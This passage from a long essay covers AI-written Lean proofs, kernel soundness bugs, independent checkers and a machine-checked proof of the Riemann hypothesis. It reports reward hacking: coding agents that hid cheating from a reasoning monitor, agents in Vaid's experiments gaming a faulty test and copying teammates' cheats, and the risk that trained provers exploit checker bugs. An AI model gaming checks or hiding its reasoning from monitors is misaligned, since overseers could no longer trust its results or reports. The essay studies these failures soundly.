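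Bastounis and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's models to look for mismatches at these two places, and it described each one in a little over three minutes. Their prompts named the passage and said they were concerned about it, which made the task easier. They also traced the differences through the code by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. They think OpenAI's proof contains more mismatches but document only these two.

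Nothing here shows that OpenAI's theorem or its written proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and Avigad and colleagues write that there seems to be little doubt about the result, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. The kernel's check covers the theorem, so a reader who wants to know whether the written proof is right has to referee it in the ordinary way.

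In a much smaller example, the written argument is wrong but the Lean proof is right. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that p(x) is never negative when x is −1 or more. It factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the product is −1 but p(0) = 1. They asked ChatGPT to turn the argument into Lean code that compiled, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took that code as confirmation of the original argument would have accepted a false factorization.

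In the usual procedure, an AI system drafts a Lean proof with the prose as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the prose. If a step in the prose is false, the system can succeed only by departing from that step. The procedure is useful for repairing proofs, but unless the system also reports what it changed, readers may not learn that the original proof contained an error.

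Bastounis and colleagues point out that if the finished Lean proof were translated back into prose, somebody would still have to confirm that the new prose was faithful to it. The translation would still be an improvement, since the writer would start from an argument that a kernel had accepted, and a puzzled reader could look up the formal version of any step.

### A theorem about translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their example uses a computer-generated list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. A textbook uses one of these polynomials to define s as the smallest natural number n for which no natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ make the polynomial equal zero. It then sets r = 1/(s + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

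The algebra is trivial, but for some polynomials the equation has a solution for every n. Then neither s nor r exists, and a faithful translator ought to refuse, but it is difficult to know when this happens.

Confirming that a single equation has no solution requires ruling out infinitely many candidates. This is as hard as the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, because an earlier theorem shows that for any program there is a polynomial equation in nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in all cases. Finding out whether s exists also requires searching over every n, which turns the question into whether some input would make a given program run forever. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not always answer that one. Bastounis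 and colleagues add further conditions of the same type to construct harder and harder problems, without limit. They summarize the result by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem".

A careless translator would not get stuck on the textbook's remark. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, s does not exist, because the polynomial equals zero whenever x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it makes s equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the identity compiles. The output contains no warning that the textbook's s does not exist.

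The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but not one that is right about almost everything mathematicians write, or one that declines when it is unsure. A cautious translator would handle the textbook example by refusing to translate "the smallest n such that…" without a proof that such an n exists. Lean has a version of the definition that requires this proof. The translator would reject some sound passages, but it would not invent a value for s.

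The theorem applies to people too. A referee who read the textbook's remark would ask the author to show that s exists in this one case, without trying to settle the question for every polynomial. Logicians proved a similar limit on theorem proving in the 1930s, when they showed that no program can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Even so, AI systems now prove hard theorems, because the theorems people care about are not chosen to defeat them.

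There is little evidence on how often translations go wrong, and it is not reassuring. In the spring of 2026 a group at Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Hales counts this as one of the milestones of the year. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who opened the files. One looked for accurate statements in a book that Meta claimed to have 56 per cent formalized, and could not find any. Another found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only with material already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. These are users' comments on a couple of the 26 books, and newer models may do better. But the kernel had accepted the declarations, and it took people who knew the subject to notice the problem.

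### A century of work on one definition

Mathematicians had to settle what their statements meant long before computers could check proofs. DeMillo and Lipton use Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, to argue that checkers leave definitions unexamined. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which shows how much care a definition can need.

By Euler's formula, a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A square frame has 16 vertices, eight around the outside and eight around the opening. If its corners are mitred, with a seam across the front and back at each one, it has 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Without the seams it has 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, but only if the front and back each count as a single ring-shaped face. Whether the frame is a counterexample therefore depends on whether a ring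 counts as a face, which Euler had no reason to ask about the solids he had in mind.

Even with Lean in 1750, Euler would have had to choose a definition of a polyhedron. If his definition had admitted mitred frames, no proof would have compiled, and he might have learned of the problem decades earlier. If he had limited it to convex solids, he could have proved the formula. He could also have defined a polyhedron as any solid for which V − E + F = 2, which would have made the theorem empty and its proof one line long. Lean's kernel would have accepted both proofs.

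Mathematicians eventually found a formula that covers the frame instead of excluding it. For a closed surface in one piece, divided into faces without holes, the sum is 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes through the solid. This gives 0 for the frame, which has one hole, and mathematicians came to use the sum to tell surfaces apart. They first had to decide that the awkward cases were worth explaining, and checking whether a proof is valid does not settle that.

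Much of nineteenth-century rigorization consisted of finding definitions that captured what mathematicians meant. Cauchy, Weierstrass and others are known at least as much for their definitions of limits, continuity and uniform convergence as for their proofs, and the proofs often became routine once the definitions were right. Formal proofs still use those definitions.

AI systems have made formal proofs much easier to produce, but they haven't yet shown that they can choose definitions well. Avigad and colleagues report that the mathematicians who started the project to formalize sphere packing in eight dimensions found that cleaning up Math, Inc.'s AI-generated code was not worth the effort. They discarded it and wrote their own, still with a good deal of help from AI. The kernel had accepted the discarded code, and nobody doubted the theorem. But the team wanted a formalization that other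 people could build on, and for that they had to decide for themselves how to set up the objects.

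## Human peers and opaque producers

The mathematicians who argued over Euler's formula and Cauchy's theorem knew whose work they were doubting, and Cauchy later restated his theorem himself. An AI system that writes a proof is a different kind of author. How much this difference matters depends on what mathematicians relied on in one another and how much of that a proof assistant's kernel can replace.

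### What mathematicians assumed about each other

People checking a proof could question its author. Scholze, for example, answered questions throughout the project from the volunteers who formalized his theorem. An AI model will answer questions too, but its account of its own reasoning is a weaker guide. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes work by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read the written reasoning of AI coding agents and look for cheating. Once the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

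Authors also had reputations to lose, which gave readers some reason to trust a careful colleague's work before checking it. Reputation was never a very good guide. Heegner's position as a schoolteacher counted against a proof that was essentially right, and Voevodsky's standing may have helped a false theorem survive for fifteen years. The OpenAI model that wrote three faulty manuscripts has no career to protect, but the company can lose its reputation, which may be one reason it withdrew them within a day.

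Mathematicians taught their methods, as Weierstrass taught uniform convergence in Berlin, so students could use a method beyond the paper that introduced it and discover its limits.

Mathematicians also made honest mistakes. Kempe believed his proof of the four-colour theorem and was not trying to hide its faulty step from referees. Honest errors occur where the author's understanding fails, which usually has little to do with where the checking is weak. Mathematicians rarely needed to state the assumption that errors were honest.

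When the only question is whether a theorem follows from the axioms, a proof assistant's kernel makes it unnecessary to question the author or rely on the author's reputation. A correct proof from an opaque system counts for exactly as much as one from Peter Scholze. The kernel does not replace teaching, however. It is less clear whether it removes the need to assume that errors are honest, because a kernel is a program that may have faults, and a producer trained to get proofs accepted may end up using them.

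On Xena, Buzzard describes how a sceptic might argue that a Lean check doesn't tell anyone much, because Lean had a soundness bug and could well have more, and AI systems will cheat for a reward. Buzzard calls the truth more subtle. The faults people found in the summer of 2026 show how much of the argument is right.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. For example, 6 goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

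On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no holes, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem could be "proved", and reported the fault. Lean's developers pushed a repair one hour after his report, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

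The kernel was missing a check on one kind of definition. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Someone writing ordinary proofs would not have run into it, because Lean's front end, which processes what a user types, makes the same check. Only a program that dealt with the kernel directly could reach the mistake.

More surprisingly, nanoda also accepted the file. It made the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had an unrelated fault, and the file triggered both faults. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and a repaired version was available a week before Gopinathan's report, but the false disproof had passed the unrepaired version.

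Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the nonprofit that develops it, suggested that people were finding such faults at about the same time because AI models strong enough to find them had recently become available. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. That is fair if users keep both programs up to date, but one person with an AI model was enough to combine the two bugs.

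### The August bug hunt

Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. Lean 4 has a different kernel, so the comparison is loose, but people are certainly searching harder for such bugs now. Patrick Hulin had found an earlier fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers repaired it on July 22, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Unlike the Collatz fault, that one did not affect anyone who used Comparator.

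After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for faults with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six repairs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classifies three of the faults as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible one. Only one could have misled someone who ran Comparator without a second checker, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them.

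The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a release on August 21 that fixed four more faults through which Lean could accept false results. One was in how Lean managed memory, and another was in a library that Lean uses for arithmetic on large numbers, so a user has to trust more than the official kernel's 8,000 or so lines. Neither of these faults affected Nanoda, which also rejected two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built on a third fault. However, Nanoda accepted a false proof that relied on the fourth.

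Other proof assistants have had the same trouble. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) attributes a number of soundness bugs in Rocq, formerly Coq, to the way its kernel handles recursive functions. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, adds that people have found soundness bugs there too. A kernel bug threatens a result like the four-colour theorem, which Gonthier formalized in Rocq, only if the proof depends on the bug. A proof written in good faith rarely does, but a producer that searches for proofs the kernel accepts is much more likely to find one that does.

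### What a second checker is worth

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in 100. The real rate for honest mistakes is surely far lower, but this one makes the arithmetic easy. If the checkers' faults are unrelated, the chance that a given false proof passes both is 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000.

The multiplication fails if the checkers share faults, because a false proof that has passed one checker is then more likely to pass the other. Nanoda was open to one of the four routes in the August 21 list. Four cases are too few for a real estimate, but if one in four were typical, a false proof would pass both checkers one time in 400. In the worst case, one checker copies the other's method and adds no protection. Lean4Lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the Collatz fault because its handling of the relevant definitions was ported from the official kernel.

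The calculation also assumes that nobody searches for a false proof that passes both. If each false proof has probability p of passing and a producer makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Faults in the two checkers | Chance that one false proof passes both | Chance that at least one of 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 10,000 | about 10% |
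| Second shares a quarter of the first's | about 1 in 400 | about 92% |
| Identical | 1 in 100 | almost certain |

A thousand attempts would be a lifetime's work for a person but very little for an AI system. Even this table overstates the checkers' reliability, because it treats the attempts as random. Someone who knows a fault in each checker may be able to build a single proof that exploits both, as the Collatz file did, in which case the multiplication doesn't apply.

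Using more checkers helps, but less than multiplying their error rates suggests. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of checkers for Lean proofs. If each accepted one false proof in 100 and their errors were independent, all 36 would accept the same false proof one time in 10⁷². That figure is not credible, because all 36 implement the same logic and programmers borrow from one another.

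### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner wanted a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. At the end of July he began with a more modest checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. This would give a guarantee for each proof it accepted, without proving anything about the checker in general. With Claude's help he got it to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

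By October 15, Lean shipped with two checkers of the kind he wanted. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote the checker con-leche and its consistency proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. The proof interprets each type in Lean as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. A true proposition corresponds to a set with a member, and a false one to the empty set. The proof shows that this interpretation exists for every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of a contradiction, because that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has none.

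The argument assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Few mathematicians will worry about this assumption, although Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lean also needs slightly more than ZFC, the standard axioms. It is as safe as ZFC with the added axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are sizes of infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match between the two systems. A statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, such as the Collatz conjecture, has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in the extended set theory. For mathematicians who are used to sets, Hales points to a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate set theory into a type theory like Lean's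 and back.

The new guarantee also assumes that the official kernel was right to accept con-leche's consistency proof. This assumption is less comfortable, because an AI system wrote the proof and people found all those faults in the kernel over the summer. This dependence is a small case of the regress that DeMillo and Lipton complain of. It is limited because a fault in the official kernel matters here only if con-leche's proof relies on it, and anybody can also run that proof through nanoda.

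The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a program written in another language, Rust, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron would be a poor independent check on that algorithm, but the consistency proof already covers it. Con-ron guards against faults in Lean's compiler, which Rust's compiler is very unlikely to share.

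Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, using fewer instructions than the official kernel. For now, the largest AI-written proofs, which people are least able to read, are also the hardest to recheck with an external checker. De Moura writes that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to projects the size of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and one recent project has more than 50 million lines.

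### Paulson's case for smaller kernels

Paulson thinks that the kernels of systems like Lean contain too much. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". Lean's kernel has built-in rules for recursive definitions, and a mistake in those rules can introduce a contradiction. In set theory or simple type theory, a programmer can assume a few basic principles and construct recursive definitions from them outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction can't make the system inconsistent, because every step must still follow the basic rules. Paulson recommends HOL Light and HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

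He also objects to storing proof objects so that other programs can check them. They take up a lot of memory, and he compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz episode, the independent checker failed too. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

The August lists are a partial answer to this, since nanoda rejected most of the false proofs. But people and AI models found those faults by searching for them, not because two checkers disagreed about somebody's theorem. Paulson's comparison also fits a trusted author better than an unknown one. De Moura argues that a kernel must reject bad input on its own, in a separate process, because somebody with a malicious proof can bypass the rest of Lean. A stored proof object makes that separation possible, and readers have good reason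 to want it when a proof comes from an AI system.

Lean's developers have moved closer to Paulson's position on the size of the kernel. A by-product of Breitner's abandoned checker was a tool that constructs Lean's recursive definitions from five basic types and proves that the constructions behave correctly, much as Paulson recommends. The tool caught both false proofs that the OpenAI agent had built on one of the August faults.

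### Whether AI systems exploit faults unasked

Hulin and Selsam used AI models to look for bugs so that Lean's developers could repair them. A model that exploited a bug because it couldn't find a real proof would be much more worrying. Breitner wrote on December 3, 2026, that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts in which a person made an agent look sneaky.

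*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's front end, since fixed, that let a command report success without the usual warning about a hole in the proof, although the kernel had not accepted any theorem. Lean users discussed the bug in May 2025 in connection with a DeepSeek model, and it was unclear whether the model had been cheating. Jason Rute noted in the Lean community's chat that outsiders had not seen the model's reasoning and that it might have treated the command as a legitimate step.

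Looking for intention may be a mistake, because a model can learn to exploit a bug without it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the kinds that earn a reward more likely. If a bug lets a bad proof through, training strengthens whatever produced it, just as it would for a good proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* therefore predicts that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward, and recommends the strictest available checks during and after training. A single bug is weak evidence for a prediction about every loophole. Breitner's observation is also limited, because AI companies train their provers in private, where he would be unlikely to see an exploit.

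### Whether AI peers correct one another

Heawood, who had no stake in Kempe's proof, examined it and found the mistake. AI agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work, so one agent might find another's mistakes in the same way. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested something close to this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer. An AI prover asked to prove a false conjecture is in a similar position, since no honest proof can succeed.

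Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Teams shared a record of the code each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do it. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record and were not told this.

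In Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But when other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all of them marked as rejected, 59 of 172 cheated anyway. After Heawood published his counterexample, a mathematician had nothing to gain by repeating Kempe's double swap. Agents, however, may have gone on copying the rejected code because it still showed a way to pass a test that honest code always failed.

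Warnings from honest teammates worked if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent did when the record marked it as accepted. Correcting the record afterwards helped only a little, as a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. People behave somewhat like this too. Vaid's explanation draws on research showing that they break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval.

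Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results vary a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also did not always last. In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents who had seen one cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

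Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem whose test was faulty by design. Kernels are rarely faulty, so these percentages can't show how often AI provers would cheat. They are better evidence of what might follow after a false proof passed. In a shared library, that proof would give other agents a false theorem to build on and an example to copy.

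Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that agents cannot aim at them. Lean's users can run every proof through several kernels before adding it to a library. Those kernels are public, so a company could train a prover against all of them, but a checker with a sound consistency proof doesn't need to be secret.

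## What the checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles and leaves unsettled

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page announcement, but no paper. The proof was too long for anyone to read, so people needed the checkers that Lean had started to include on October 15, which have their own consistency proofs.

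In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the conjecture gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

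Alpöge first gave the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages of "slop", which he thought inappropriate to post. Three days later he admitted that the number was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, about six times as long as the classification of finite simple groups. The Lean code is no easier to read. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, calculates that just reading 17 million lines, at the speed of ordinary English prose, would take more than 13 working years.

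### One day of checking

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof and went through Buzzard's four questions in turn.

Alpöge took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, so he had no chance to distort it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), which describes the project that produced the statement, appeared sixteen months before the proof. Mathlib's statement, which Sutherland prints in full, differs from the usual wording in two small ways. In it, the excluded zeros are −2(n + 1) instead of −2n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same feature that makes the careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem false. It also excludes the number 1. The zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns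 one by convention. Excluding 1 keeps this convention from affecting the hypothesis.

The rest depends on whether Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is a good test of the surrounding theory. Few other famous problems rest on definitions tested in this way. The Hodge conjecture, for example, does not.

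Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's 175,187 files and obtained the same export, a plain list of definitions, theorems and proof objects. Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious author could in principle tamper with a check. The export is only data, so a checker can read it without running any of the author's code.

To confirm that the code proves the right theorem, volunteers wrote a short file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche both found that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement in that file.

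Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers all accepted the export. De Moura had doubts about running external checkers on projects of this size, but one of them, nanoda, finished in 28 minutes on an 80-thread machine, according to Sutherland. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because it used a kind of definition they did not support. A newer version of con-leche accepted it that evening in just over three minutes.

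Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the check using the archive that Alpöge had published. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all the files compiled, the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the official kernel and nanoda both accepted everything. He published his scripts and a dated log so anyone can repeat the check.

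The checks were less independent of the proof's producer than their number suggests. Claude helped find the proof and write the code, and it also wrote con-leche. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This is a reason to value the parts of the process that owed least to Claude. The official kernel and nanoda are older programs by other people, and a corrupted export would have had to come out identical on dozens of computers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Con-leche's consistency proof makes even that possibility remote, so it is reasonable to treat the theorem as settled.

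### How much of the argument people can follow

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results announced that day, all involving Alpöge, from most to least "digested". First was a proof, which people can read, that the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity can produce infinite speeds without any outside force. Second was the same claim for the Navier–Stokes equations. The strategy of building an approximate solution by computer, then proving that an exact one lies nearby, is broadly clear, but the paper still needs proper writing. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last because it existed only in Lean.

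All three came with Lean code, so a kernel would give them the same verdict. Tao's order reflects a difference that the kernel would not detect. He expected the Riemann proof to take time to digest, but thought it helped to have a human author to ask. That help is only partial. McBurnett quotes Alpöge as admitting that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and Alpöge has also said that he is not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used.

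The more accessible half of the argument concerns sums over the primes and their powers. Such a sum, taken up to some number y, equals a main term plus one wave for each zero of the zeta function. A zero with real part 1/2 adds a wave whose height grows like √y, while a zero with real part 0.6 would add one that grows like y^0.6. When y is 10²⁰, the second wave would be about a hundred times as high as the first, roughly 10¹² compared with 10¹⁰. A proof that the sum never exceeds its main term by much more than √y would therefore rule out zeros with real part 0.6. An upper bound is enough, because a wave that falls far below the main term also rises far above it.

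According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, Alpöge's proof establishes an upper bound of this kind for certain combinations of such sums. The bound is x^(1/2 + 9ε), for arbitrarily small ε. It holds on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y, and a further argument shows that this is enough to rule out any zero with real part above 1/2. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero to the right of the line with one to the left, so there are none on the left either.

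The upper bound is the hard part to prove. Its proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, along with a great deal of other number theory. Tao's first impression was that the proof needed the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and symmetry.

Alpöge traces the idea to Sergei Stepanov, who proved an analogue of the hypothesis about the number of solutions to an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes to high order at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 can vanish to order 10 at no more than 10 points, so a higher order gives a tighter bound on the number of solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing to high order. According to Alpöge, each theta lift in the chain substitutes for one more order of vanishing.

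Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with Claude and AI tools from OpenAI and Google. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound that he labels (M) and two estimates that he proves from published theorems. He does not prove (M) but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright, and works through the simplest case in full.

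The guide leaves thirteen steps unproved, which would be a fatal flaw in an ordinary paper. Its readers still know that the final theorem is true, because a kernel has accepted a complete proof. But no kernel has checked Rubinstein's wording of the thirteen hypotheses, so one of them could be slightly wrong even though the theorem is true.

On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a far shorter Lean proof of the same theorems in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day with six kernels, and all six accepted it. Alpöge had bet that most of his own version was unnecessary, and the compact edition is less than a two-hundredth as long. At Cutts's reading speed, the readable edition would take about 500 hours to read, or three months of working days. It is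 four times as long as the compact one because explaining a proof and shortening it are conflicting goals.

Number theorists have also begun to lecture on the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a packed talk in Cambridge. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, December 2, 2026) derives the hypothesis from a bound on averages of a prime sum sampled only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, which are enough to reveal any zero to the right of the line. Holtz warns that the bound itself is not derived there. Rubinstein likewise explains why an upper bound on prime sums implies the Riemann hypothesis without proving the bound.

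### What came with certainty in the nineteenth century

When Stokes and Seidel found the error in Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions, analysts got both certainty and an explanation from the same idea, uniform convergence. The checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far provided the two separately, with much more certainty than explanation.

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful in itself. Williams notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if it is true, and once the checks were complete, those consequences no longer depended on an unproved assumption. Alpöge's code covers only the zeta function and a family of close relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions, and some theorems assume the same thing of wider families.

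These consequences are the best answer to Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician whom Cutts quotes. A year before the release, Ellenberg said that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof. He also said, "I just don't care that that exists." De Toffoli and Duede would agree that it is not a proof, because they require a proof to be intelligible. But a number theorist whose best theorem assumed the Riemann hypothesis has a good reason to care, because the theorem no longer needs that assumption.

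The proof has done less to explain why the hypothesis is true. Few people were surprised by the conclusion, since mathematicians had assumed it for decades. They had also long known that a strong enough bound on prime sums would imply the hypothesis, so Rubinstein and Holtz explain most fully the half of the proof that was already less mysterious. When Buzzard said that nobody knew why the theorem was true, the missing explanation was why the upper bound holds.

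That reason might also be useful elsewhere. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like this partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge's parallel between theta lifts and Stepanov's orders of vanishing could be such a connection. Williams thinks it is impossible to tell while the proof is so long and rough, which is a fair judgement in the proof's first days.

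### Whether anyone will want the explanation

A certificate can make a proof easier to understand. Brian Conrad spent months on Masullo's draft before other readers reported problems in it, and nobody studying Alpöge's proof runs that risk. People simplifying the proof can also remove large parts of it, because a kernel will reject any version that no longer proves the theorem. Without that check, Sernau's team could hardly have trusted a version that discarded more than 99 per cent of the code.

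An earlier result about the same zeros offers some evidence. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, where Riemann conjectured that all of them lie. The previous record was slightly more than 5/12. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof by Lamzouri from September and an improvement to 67.35 per cent by Knausgård from October. In November, Ye's *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026) gave another proof, based on older papers by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu. Ye asks whether somebody could have combined their methods "26 years before Claude". People had found two new proofs of the theorem within about three months.

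The August paper, however, contained parts that other people could pick out and reuse. Its bound of two thirds also left room for improvement.

Tao has described how this process could fail. In early September 2026 he wrote about whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so an answer would change little in practice, and the problem matters mainly for the mathematics people develop while working on it. Tao had thought it one of the most promising candidates for AI-assisted work that would both solve a problem and prepare the next round of progress. He now feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem as a source of further advances.

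OpenAI announced its solution five days later. Work on the problem continued, and in November Buckmaster and Alpöge published the stronger result, without an outside force. This is only weak evidence against Tao's fear, because they had been working on the problem before OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI had left the stronger version open.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves fewer prizes of that kind, because nobody can improve on a result that covers all the zeros. The hypothesis fixes where the zeros are, but it leaves open whether each is simple, meaning that the function vanishes there only to first order. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function*, which cites Alpöge's announcement, is about that question. Mathematicians can also try to extend the method to the wider families, which will probably require understanding it. These are real incentives for specialists, but weaker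 ones for somebody who had hoped to solve the original problem.

Masullo had worked on his proof for more than a decade, and Ravi Vakil posted the draft a year earlier than planned because of Alpöge's announcement, according to Torres. Even if Masullo repairs the proof, he can no longer be the first to prove the hypothesis. His might still be the more instructive proof, and Tao's proposal to give more credit for digestion would reward him for that. But a graduate student choosing a problem today cannot count on that proposal being adopted.

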